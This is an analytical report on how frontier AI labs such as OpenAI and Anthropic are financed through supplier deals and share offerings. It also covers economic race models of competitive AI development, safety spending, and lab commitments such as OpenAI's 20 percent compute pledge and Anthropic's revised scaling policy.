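Because Microsoft receives a share of revenue rather than profit, OpenAI has to pay even while it loses money. If Microsoft's 20 percent share applied to all of OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue, the payment would be $7 billion, or about 16 percent of the cash OpenAI expects to use up this year. Microsoft can therefore profit from OpenAI's growth long before OpenAI does.

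Chip orders can also earn the customer a stake in the supplier. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10 percent of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI receives the shares in stages as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's stock price reaches set targets. In effect, AMD gave OpenAI a discount on its chips in the form of stock.

### Anthropic's terms with its suppliers

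Anthropic has spread its purchases across more suppliers, many of which also finance it. The table combines terms from Zinner's two articles with contract details from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

| Supplier | Recent or promised financing | What Anthropic has agreed to buy | Conditions on further money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $5 billion of shares in April 2026, up to $15 billion more | At least $110.0 billion of cloud services through April 2036 | Released in $5 billion steps as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity |
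| Google | About $10 billion of shares in March and $10 billion in November, up to $10 billion more | At least $121.3 billion of cloud services through July 2033, plus later capacity | Depends on computing contracts and revenue targets |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion of credit, about $1 billion of shares | $161 billion of chip leases | Anthropic can use the credit only for chip rent |
| AMD | $2.5 billion of shares, up to $2.5 billion more | AMD chips | Depends on delivery and installation of the chips |

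Amazon lent Anthropic $8 billion between 2023 and 2025 through notes that convert into shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Before the public offering, $6.2 billion of this remained as interest-free loans because converting it would have taken Amazon above a 12 percent ownership cap that only Amazon could waive. If the loans had come due, Amazon could have recovered the money by reducing what it paid Anthropic under their commercial agreements. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic.

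These investments have already been very profitable on paper. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, about twice what it had lent. Amazon also offers Claude to its cloud customers, so it can earn money from Anthropic as an investor, a supplier and a reseller.

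Broadcom's arrangement is closer to a loan. Its notes replace rent that Anthropic would otherwise pay in cash. They carry 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter, and the rate rises to 13 percent for notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period. If Anthropic used the notes to cover $1 billion of rent and left the debt alone for five years, it would owe

$1 billion × (1 + 0.09/4)²⁰ = $1.56 billion.

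At 13 percent, Anthropic would owe $1.90 billion. The credit could get it through a bad year, but would be expensive for a company with so much cash.

Despite these ties, suppliers provide a minority of the money. Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May 2026 included $15 billion from large cloud companies. In November, Anthropic received, before fees, $91.6 billion from its public offering and $26.0 billion from Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other chip and computing companies (Anthropic, 2026). Suppliers and other industry partners therefore contributed at least $41 billion of the roughly $183 billion raised, or 22 percent. Some of that money was not new. Zinner explains that the November purchases by Google and AMD replaced $12.5 billion of financing the two had already promised.

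The suppliers' shares carry no general vote, but their contracts influence what Anthropic does by setting conditions on when it receives their money. The public conditions tie payment to revenue growth and installed capacity, though the exact targets are redacted. Google can also postpone money tied to revenue targets, so Anthropic could lose access to some of its financing just when slow sales made it necessary.

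### Labs that ran short of money

Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi, is the clearest case of a well-funded lab that gave up on the frontier. It raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 from Microsoft, Nvidia and several wealthy technology investors. It trained competitive models but never found a business that could pay for much larger ones. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's technology.

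Inflection survived as a smaller company selling AI to businesses. One of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman, took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI division. The researchers went on building models at Microsoft, which had far more money, and in 2025 Suleyman's team released a language model trained in-house. Amazon made a similar deal with the founders of Adept in June 2024, and Google did so with the founders of Character.AI that August.

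Elon Musk's xAI grew quickly by spending heavily, reportedly about $1 billion a month in 2025. In February 2026, SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought it in a share exchange that valued xAI at $250 billion. xAI is a less certain example of a lab that ran out of money, because it had recently raised funds and was not about to close. But the purchase gave it a parent company with a profitable satellite internet business. SpaceX then raised about $75 billion in its own public offering in June, according to *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026).

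SpaceX's computing business now depends heavily on a competitor. Cape Fear Advisors notes that one unnamed customer paid SpaceX $5.0 billion in the third quarter, more than a third of SpaceX's revenue, and that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. Money from Claude's users and Anthropic's investors therefore helps support SpaceX, which owns Grok, xAI's model. Some of SpaceX's chips are also used for Anthropic's research instead of xAI's.

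Inflection and Adept stopped competing at the frontier, but their leading researchers continued development at companies that did not need to make money from models right away. A shortage of money therefore seems to concentrate AI development in fewer companies more than it slows it down.

The cases are not a random sample, because famous founders attract buyers and a less prominent lab that quietly stops training large models may not. All of the deals took place when large technology companies had plenty of cash and wanted AI researchers. If every lab ran short of money at once, some would probably find no buyer, and the buyers would not need to keep every team working on frontier models.

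### What would happen if investors stopped paying

If capital markets closed, OpenAI would be affected first. If it reaches its forecast of $105 billion in revenue in 2027 and still uses up $40 billion of cash, it will spend about $145 billion. Without new money or savings to draw on, it would have to cut that spending by 28 percent. If it cut everything evenly, including research compute, research would run at about 85 percent of the planned speed under Gan's square-root assumption. If revenue only doubled to $70 billion, it would have to cut spending by more than half, and research would run at about 69 percent of the planned speed.

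Even in the second case, OpenAI's research would continue if customers stayed and suppliers agreed to renegotiate. OpenAI might instead sell itself or merge with a richer company. Microsoft could more easily carry on some of the work because it already has the right to use OpenAI's models through 2032.

Anthropic can go much longer before it runs out of cash. Just before its offering, Ortutay wrote that the company would probably run through its cash quickly unless it raised more. The offering raised $117 billion. Together with its cash at the end of June, that makes about $249 billion. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate, Anthropic paid only for the compute it has already ordered, and its other costs stayed at about $23 billion a year (excluding the donation charges), it would lose about $25 billion in the first year and $72 billion a year after that. Its cash would then last about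 four years, or a little under three if revenue fell by half.

Anthropic's suppliers could run short of money before Anthropic does. Some of them borrow to buy chips and build data centers, and Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that they may deliver late, charge more or fail to deliver if they lose that financing. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda ends if Lambda cannot secure a lease on its facility. Of the $213.8 billion in conditional or cancellable commitments, Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion by September 2027. A credit squeeze would therefore mostly reduce the capacity Anthropic expects later in the decade, and it would also release Anthropic from some of the bills.

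Investment firms have also become part of this chain. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported $36 billion debt deal in which a separate company would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Without such loans, Anthropic would have to pay for the chips with its own cash or do without them. Musk wrote in October that debt markets had already closed almost completely to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers. His own company competes with many of them, but OpenAI's difficulty raising $20 billion suggests that investors have become more selective.

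Google and Meta could keep paying for training with advertising revenue, although a financial crisis severe enough to close the markets would probably reduce advertising too. The two companies would also face less competition for chips and researchers. After the telecom crash of 2001, newcomers could buy the failed companies' networks cheaply and use them for decades. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper, argues that an AI crash would not help newcomers in the same way, because AI chips wear out or become obsolete within one to three years.

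That estimate may be too short. The claim that chips physically fail so soon relies partly on an unnamed Google engineer, and large technology companies spread the cost of such equipment over five or six years. If the chips last that long, then after a crash any lab that still had money could buy plenty of cheap computing. Anthropic would benefit only partly, since it would still owe the minimum payments on its existing contracts at pre-crash prices.

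## Whether a larger commercial prize or more competitors makes development faster

A lab's funding limits how fast it can develop AI, but even a well-funded lab has to choose how fast to go. Economists study that choice with race models, in which each competitor makes its best choice given what the others do. The outcome is a *Nash equilibrium* when no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice. The models can show how the outcome changes when the prize grows or another lab enters, but they cannot predict when AI will arrive.

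### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning but also lowers the chance of disaster if it wins.

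In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a competitor's AI works, where *e* is called enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. For companies, *e* corresponds roughly to the commercial prize, since it measures how much a team loses if a competitor wins.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

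*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 percent. Cutting safety slightly improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the team's carelessness only matters if it wins, which happens less often in a larger field.

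The formula multiplies enmity by the number of teams, so halving one exactly offsets doubling the other. A smaller prize could therefore make up for more competitors, at least in this simple case.

Better information makes the race more dangerous. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. Suppose *e* is 1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.2, the runner-up could win by cutting its own safety, and would prefer that to losing. With *μ* again at 1, the chance of disaster becomes 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five.

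Adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability, because the weak teams take the risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many competitors. If capability matters much more than risk-taking (*μ* = 6) and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2.1 percent to 0.5 percent.

In the model, each team makes one choice and the race is over, so the formulas describe how carefully the winner builds its AI but not how soon. Teams can also get ahead only by cutting safety, whereas a real lab can rent more chips. Armstrong and colleagues suggest several refinements, including teams with different levels of enmity and a race that unfolds over time.

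### What a month of delay costs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds time and rivals to the model of compute described earlier. The race covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of *N* labs chooses a constant share *x* of its compute for capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

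As in the earlier model, halving a lab's research share slows it by less than half, and its compute keeps growing. Cutting the share from 50 to 25 percent therefore lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22.

Gan measures danger by *hazard*, the rate at which a catastrophe would occur. The hazard added up over the whole takeoff period is the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). For example, a cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75 percent probability.

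Delay lowers *H* by giving safety researchers time to learn more before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also raises *H* because the world spends more months with models that are already dangerous. Let *V* be the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers *H*. With Gan's numbers, *V* is about 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month, when labs put half their compute into research.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab hoped to earn, so all the labs share the hazard. If *N* labs are equally fast, each contributes 1/*N* of the total hazard, so a lab that waits a month on its own lowers the total by only *V*/*N*.

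What it gives up depends on the contest for the prize. Four more symbols describe that contest:

- *B* is the value of each lab's business at the end of the race, whether or not it wins.
- *Π* is the extra value that goes to the winner.
- *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value, or *Π* / (*Π* + *NB*).
- *κ* measures how much an early arrival helps. At Gan's value of 0.075 a month, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

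Suppose three equal labs compete for a prize worth 3*B*. Each has a one-third chance of winning, so each expects to end up with 2*B*. A month's delay lowers a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs it 0.05*B*, or 2.5 percent of what it expects. Waiting a month for the money costs another 0.25 percent, the monthly discount rate *r*. The lab will accept the delay only if the total hazard falls by at least 2.75 percent. Since *V*/3 must be at least 2.75 percent, *V* must be at least 8.25 percent. For any number of equal labs, the condition is

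*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

If a common rule slows every lab equally, no lab loses ground to another and the hazard falls at all of them. A month's delay is then worthwhile whenever *V* is at least *r*, or 0.25 percent. A lab deciding alone would need 33 times as much safety from the same month to justify the delay.

In Gan's main example, three racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If all three followed the common rule that is best for them, they would put 0.06 percent into research and finish in 69 months, with a 6 percent risk. The race intensity in this example is the difference between the two completion times, 51 months. A rule that could delay completion by at most 12 months would still lower the risk to 47 percent.

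These values are illustrative calibrations, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose *κ* so that racing labs would put half their compute into research. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain labs devoting half their compute to research, but it cannot show that competition makes them do so.

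How much of the risk comes from competition for the prize also depends on how dangerous AI is and which cause of racing is removed first. In the main example, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent if arriving early did not help a lab win, which is 91 percent of the reduction a common rule achieves. But the labs also race because each ignores most of the harm its speed does to the others. If Gan removes that problem first, ending the advantage of arriving early accounts for only 39 percent of the reduction. When the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, these shares fall from 91 to 69 percent and from 39 to 20 percent.

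### A bigger prize or another lab

Gan varies the number of labs and the size of the prize separately, leaving *κ* unchanged. The prize is 3*B* in the first three rows, and there are three labs in the last two rows.

| Case | Compute used for research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs (prize share 0.5) | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
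| Four labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Prize share 0.25 | 8.4% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Prize share 0.75 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The research share cannot exceed 95 percent because the other 5 percent goes to safety. It reaches that limit in both the four-lab race and the race for the largest prize. With three labs, a prize share of 0.25 means the prize is worth as much as one lab's ordinary business, and a share of 0.75 means it is worth nine times as much.

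A bigger prize makes each month of delay more expensive. Adding another lab does too, because that lab could take the prize, and it also leaves each lab responsible for a smaller share of the total danger.

Gan's result for the number of labs depends on the assumption that each new lab brings its own full supply of compute but doesn't change the total danger if all the labs keep the same research share. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, having more labs can lead individual labs to slow down. Total risk still rises with each added lab in the cases Gan calculated, which cover one to five labs.

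*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that firms divide a fixed pool of resources, whereas in the previous model each additional lab adds resources. Each firm splits its share between speed and safety. When the industry is divided among more firms, more of the pool goes to speed, which brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner and makes it more dangerous. More competitors therefore speed up the race in both models.

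Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway. In a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the policy school where two of the three work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

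The argument that richer labs are safer depends on this critical number. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, the extra resources can also make AGI safer because firms can pursue both safety and speed, but if there are more, the resources make it more dangerous. UChicago Harris reports that Dziuda therefore favors limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, rather than simply restricting resources.

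*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) looks at the end of the race, when either of two rivals could deploy a powerful system. Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, the system has an even chance of being safe, and the second company gets nothing. A catastrophe would hurt both companies equally, so its severity doesn't affect whether a company is better off going first or second. Going first is better whenever the prize is above $20 billion.

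If a catastrophe would cost each company $100 billion, the first company breaks even on average only when the prize reaches $120 billion. Between $20 billion and $120 billion, a range Tan calls the "suicide region", both companies would rush to deploy even though each expects to lose money. Sharing the prize reduces the rush. If the second company receives a quarter of the prize, the value at which the companies start to rush doubles to $40 billion. If it receives 40 percent, that value rises to $100 billion.

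The size of the catastrophe is irrelevant to the company's decision in Tan's model only because the company expects its rival to deploy if it does not. If both could wait, the size would matter. It also matters in Gan's model, where a lab can remove some of the danger by slowing down. Tan's assumption that the second company gets almost nothing fits today's AI market poorly, since leads have been short and several labs sell similar models.

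A company can also speed up this race because it thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If it gives its own system a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 50 percent, going first is worth an extra $10 billion to it. That amount grows the more the company fears a catastrophe. A lab that thinks it should be at the frontier because it is careful can therefore end up hurrying, especially if its competitors think the same about themselves.

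### Slowing down alone

Gan also calculates that if one of the three labs cut its research to the common-rule level of 0.06 percent, the other two would cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The risk would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would bring. Most of this smaller reduction would come from the first lab's own restraint, since the risk would fall to about 61 percent even if the other two did not slow at all.

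Smaller steps have similarly little effect. If one lab cuts its research to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, while a rule requiring all three labs to do so would lower it to 52 percent.

Rivals do not always slow down in response. When one lab falls back, each of the others becomes more likely to win. It then has more to lose in a catastrophe, but an extra month's lead can also become more useful to it. The fear of loss prevails if the prize is large enough. For a small change in one lab's speed, the dividing line is

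*Π*/*B* = *N*(*N* − 2).

When one of three labs slows down, its rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's ordinary business and speed up if it is worth less. With four labs, the prize must be worth more than eight times that business for rivals to slow down. A larger prize makes the whole race faster, but it can also make competitors more willing to follow one lab's restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic that rivals will follow. According to UChicago Harris, competitors in their model respond to a credible promise of slower, safer development by slowing down themselves, which can leave all the firms better off.

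Requiring more safety research also reduces the risk less when labs can respond by increasing their other research. If every lab had to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the three racing labs would raise their other research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving nothing for customers, and the risk would fall to 53.6 percent. Adding a common rule on research would bring it down to 4.1 percent.

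The labs speed up because safety work makes moving fast less dangerous. When Gan makes safety research more productive instead of increasing the amount of it, the faster race cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit. In this model, an agreement like the White House Accord, which adds audits but does not limit research speed, would therefore lower the risk without slowing the race.

### When two firms can respond to each other

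In Gan's model, labs choose their research shares once and cannot react if another lab breaks a promise. Fudenberg and Koh study two profit-maximizing firms that can change speed at any time, and find conditions under which both would hold back without a government forcing them.

In the model, safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Firms face no danger while their capabilities stay at or below the level that safety knowledge covers. If the more advanced firm exceeds that level, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by advancing together at speed *g*.

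At top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate *β*. Suppose *α* is 30 percent a year, *β* is 20 percent and *g* is one half. If both race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. If both pace themselves, profits grow by 5 percent. In the simplest version, the hazard is the same however far the firms have outrun safety, and the result depends on its size:

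- Below 5 percent a year, the extra growth from racing is worth more than the danger, even to both firms together, so they cannot sustain pacing.
- From 5 to 15 percent, either outcome can last. Both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- Above 15 percent, a firm in the lead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing by both is no longer an equilibrium.

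The lower limit is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the extra profit growth both firms get from racing together. The upper limit is (1 − *g*)*α*, the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone. Faster safety progress lowers both limits and makes pacing easier.

In the middle range, the threat that any violation will start a permanent race can keep both firms pacing themselves. The threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. If a firm can develop a model in secret for six months and *g* is one half, it can gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival responds. A longer delay in detection makes cheating more attractive, and if the delay is too long, the threat no longer sustains the agreement. Outside evaluators working inside the labs, as Amodei proposes, could shorten this delay.

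These formulas also suggest that the kind of prize matters. If a lab's progress mostly opens new markets, *α* is high and racing becomes more attractive. If the prize comes mostly from taking the other lab's customers, *β* is close to *α*, and the labs gain little when both race. Raising *β* from 20 to 28 percent in the example would lower the first limit from 5 percent to 1 percent. Two labs competing for the same customers could then agree to slow down at a much lower level of danger, although they could still end up racing.

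A lab's finances could affect its pacing by changing how much it cares about future profits. When the hazard grows as firms move further past the point of safety, firms that care more about future profits find pacing easier to sustain. A lab that may run out of money next year has little reason to care about profits in ten years.

The model makes cooperation easier than it would be in practice because it has only two firms, and both know exactly how capable AI can become before safety knowledge is no longer sufficient. Real labs disagree about that limit, so a lab that sincerely believed its AI system was safe could look to the others as if it were cheating.

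### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Participants played in pairs as companies developing a technology.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice one and a half. An Unsafe choice also earned more points immediately: 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival played Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, far more than anyone could expect to earn from the rounds themselves.

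A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose all the points from the race, a risk the loser did not face. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that differed between groups. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing the points.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the other two groups.

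The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The strongest was that after a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose it too in the next round roughly doubled. Players who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The paper's title refers to falling behind, but its evidence on this is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for the player's first choice. After a player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, the player was slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again when further ahead.

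These patterns came from exploratory analysis, so they need a new experiment to confirm them. Every game had two players and the same prize, so the experiment did not test whether a bigger prize or more competitors makes people less careful. Only a player who won or tied faced the danger, whereas a catastrophe in the models harms everyone. A player who gambled on catching up therefore risked the points already earned only if the gamble succeeded. The results do support one assumption in Fudenberg and Koh's model, that competitors respond to each other's recent behavior.

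Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the game with two to five players. Adding competitors did not steadily increase or reduce unsafe play, and the pattern differed between models. Some of the models could recite the rules but had trouble keeping track of the race or calculating payoffs, and changing the wording could change their choices. Their play is weak evidence of how the companies that build such models would behave.

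### Sharing what labs learn

In Gan's model, if every lab immediately published everything it learned about building stronger models, labs would slow to the same pace as under a common rule, even without one. They would all work from the same frontier, which would advance according to their average research effort.

No lab could get ahead in this situation, so research would not improve its chance of winning the prize. Each lab would also take full account of the danger. With three labs, one lab's extra research would add as much to the total hazard as it would if the labs worked separately, but it would bring the arrival date forward by only a third as much, because it is averaged with the others' work. A month's delay is therefore worthwhile when *V* is at least *r*, as under a common rule. If the labs kept their findings private but the prize no longer depended on speed, *V* would have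 to be at least 3*r*.

Releasing an open-weight model shares much less, because the weights do not reveal all the methods and failed experiments behind it. Gan lists three other ways in which real releases differ from complete sharing:

- A release usually comes after a delay, during which the developer keeps its lead.
- Labs continue other research in private, which gives them a reason to hurry.
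- Foreign competitors can use the published findings too, and the model does not include them.

A lab in the lead would also have to give up its best chance of winning the prize, so it has little reason to start sharing on its own. The draft paper *IAEA Solution* (2022) models races between countries or other rivals whose technology could harm everyone, and finds that a leader might share under some conditions. It would share some of its discoveries so that those behind it no longer find it worthwhile to race. This can work even when nobody can check whether the others are keeping their side of the agreement, and sometimes when paying them to stay out would not. The outcome depends heavily on how far behind they are.

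Sharing therefore slows development for different reasons in the two models. In Gan's model, no lab can be ahead, while in the 2022 draft a clear leader gives its followers enough to make them stop competing. An open-weight release that helps a trailing lab almost catch up could instead speed up development, by turning a distant follower into a serious competitor.

### How the division of profits changes the race

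None of these models includes chipmakers, cloud companies or app stores, so applying them to the division of AI profits requires some inference. Labs in Gan's model also earn nothing from customers during the race, so they can devote 95 percent of their compute to research without losing revenue. Anthropic, whose customers pay for nearly all its costs, could not do the same without spending its reserves. Gan's model also leaves out the extra sales that a better AI system brings each month, which would give a lab another reason to hurry.

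Within those limits, the formula suggests that lower profits do not necessarily slow the race. Suppose chipmakers raise their prices and take half of everything each lab would have earned. The prize *Π* and the ordinary business *B* both fall by half, so their ratio stays the same. The labs are poorer but have just as much reason to race, so any slowdown would have to come from the financing effect.

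Cheap, interchangeable models reduce the winner's advantage. If the prize falls from 3*B* to *B*, three labs cut their research from 50 to 8.4 percent and take about 29 months instead of 18. But cheap models may bring in more competitors, since a new lab can build on open models and does not have to persuade customers to break long contracts. On Gan's main assumptions, nine labs competing for the smaller prize would be as fast as three competing for the larger one.

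A slower race may not be much safer if each additional lab adds its own danger. In that case, nine labs competing for the smaller prize would each put only about 3 percent of their compute into research and take about 37 months, twice as long as the original three labs. The risk of catastrophe would still be about 70 percent, compared with 75 percent for the original three, because nine labs would be developing dangerous models instead of three. Gan checked his results only for up to five labs, so this calculation assumes that the same formulas hold for nine.

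Companies that build applications on cheap models would not count as competitors, because they do not train frontier models. Low profits could also drive labs out, as happened to Inflection. The smaller prize and the smaller number of labs would then both slow the race. High profits could speed it up by attracting new labs and increasing what each could win.

Customer lock-in affects the contest through *κ*. The first lab gains little by being early if customers can easily move to a better model that arrives six months later, and more if they are locked in. In Gan's example, halving *κ* has the same effect as halving the prize share, and doubling *κ* pushes research to the 95 percent limit. Lower switching costs would therefore make an early lead less valuable, although they might also attract more labs.

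Companies that own distribution may have less reason to race than labs with no other business. Google and Meta earn large profits from advertising, so *B* is high for them, and they would lose those profits in a catastrophe. For a lab whose whole value depends on winning, *B* is close to zero and the prize is nearly everything. But this difference disappears if Google would also lose its search business by coming second in AI, because that business would then be part of the prize.

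## Whether safety work grows with profit

A lab's reasons to hurry depend more on what it could win than on what it earns now. Safety work might depend more on current earnings, since the lab has to pay for researchers and chips. But a growing lab can easily spend more on safety while giving it a smaller share of the budget and no more power to delay a release.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost about $1.5 billion a month in the first half of 2026 and about $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter. If Anthropic had spent 5 percent of that amount on safety in the first half and 2.5 percent in the third quarter, its monthly safety spending would still have risen, from about $75 million to $82 million.

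Whether the amount a lab spends on safety matters more than the share of its budget depends on the work. Testing a new model for dangerous abilities takes about the same effort whether a million people use it or a hundred million, so the amount matters more. Monitoring what AI agents do takes more effort as the number of agents grows, so a monitoring team will fall behind if its budget grows more slowly than the company.

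The authority to delay a model isn't a budget item. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, a power that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured when the company restructured in October 2025, while it was losing billions of dollars. The power costs little to grant, though halting a release could cost the company a great deal.

### What the labs disclose

No frontier lab appears to publish its safety spending regularly. US accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development expense but not to divide it by purpose. Published analyses of Anthropic's prospectus give detailed figures for compute, donations and commitments, but no total for safety. In the first half of 2026, at least $6.6 billion of compute went to uses that no customer paid for directly, and safety work was one of several such uses.

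On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic gives its public purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That purpose doesn't set a minimum budget for safety work either. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary business matters.

Information about safety staff is patchy. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Elon Musk has said that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety, which Mowshowitz calls "bonkers crazy, especially if true" in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in 2024 that the number of people there working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. Google DeepMind's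 main team for such work grew by 39 percent in 2023 and another 37 percent in the first part of 2024. In its 2024 safety policy, Anthropic expected 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on protecting its more dangerous models from theft, which is only part of safety work.

Labs are more willing to publish what they give to outsiders than what they spend on their own safety work. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a research fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute. The grant equals about 0.02 percent of OpenAI's 2025 spending, but it does not measure the company's internal safety work.

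In a 2024 article in Science, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed a much higher standard, calling on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Outsiders can't tell how close any lab comes to that share.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI formed the Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then.

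The wording fixed an amount, not a share of future compute. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had grown from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 percent of what OpenAI had two years later. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while safety research received a rapidly shrinking share. (The promised amount would be larger if it included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, and smaller if the company meant to spread the 20 percent over all four years.)

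Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never come close to providing even the 20 percent and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike both left that month. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

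In August 2024 Altman described the promise differently, saying that at least 20 percent of computing resources would go to "safety efforts across the entire company". Under that version, the amount set aside would grow with the company's total compute. But the new category was much broader, and could include filtering ChatGPT's answers as well as research on controlling future models. Altman gave no figures that would let outsiders check whether the company kept the promise.

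OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled from about $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024, according to Friar, so stalled growth does not explain the team's shortage of chips. But OpenAI was also losing money. A profitable lab might have kept the promise more easily, though it would still have had to take the chips from customers or other research.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if their abilities outpaced its safeguards. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

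The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the grounds that a lone pause would let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it has a significant lead and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant. A lab with plenty of cash could therefore continue development as long as a rival was close behind, which is usually the case in this industry.

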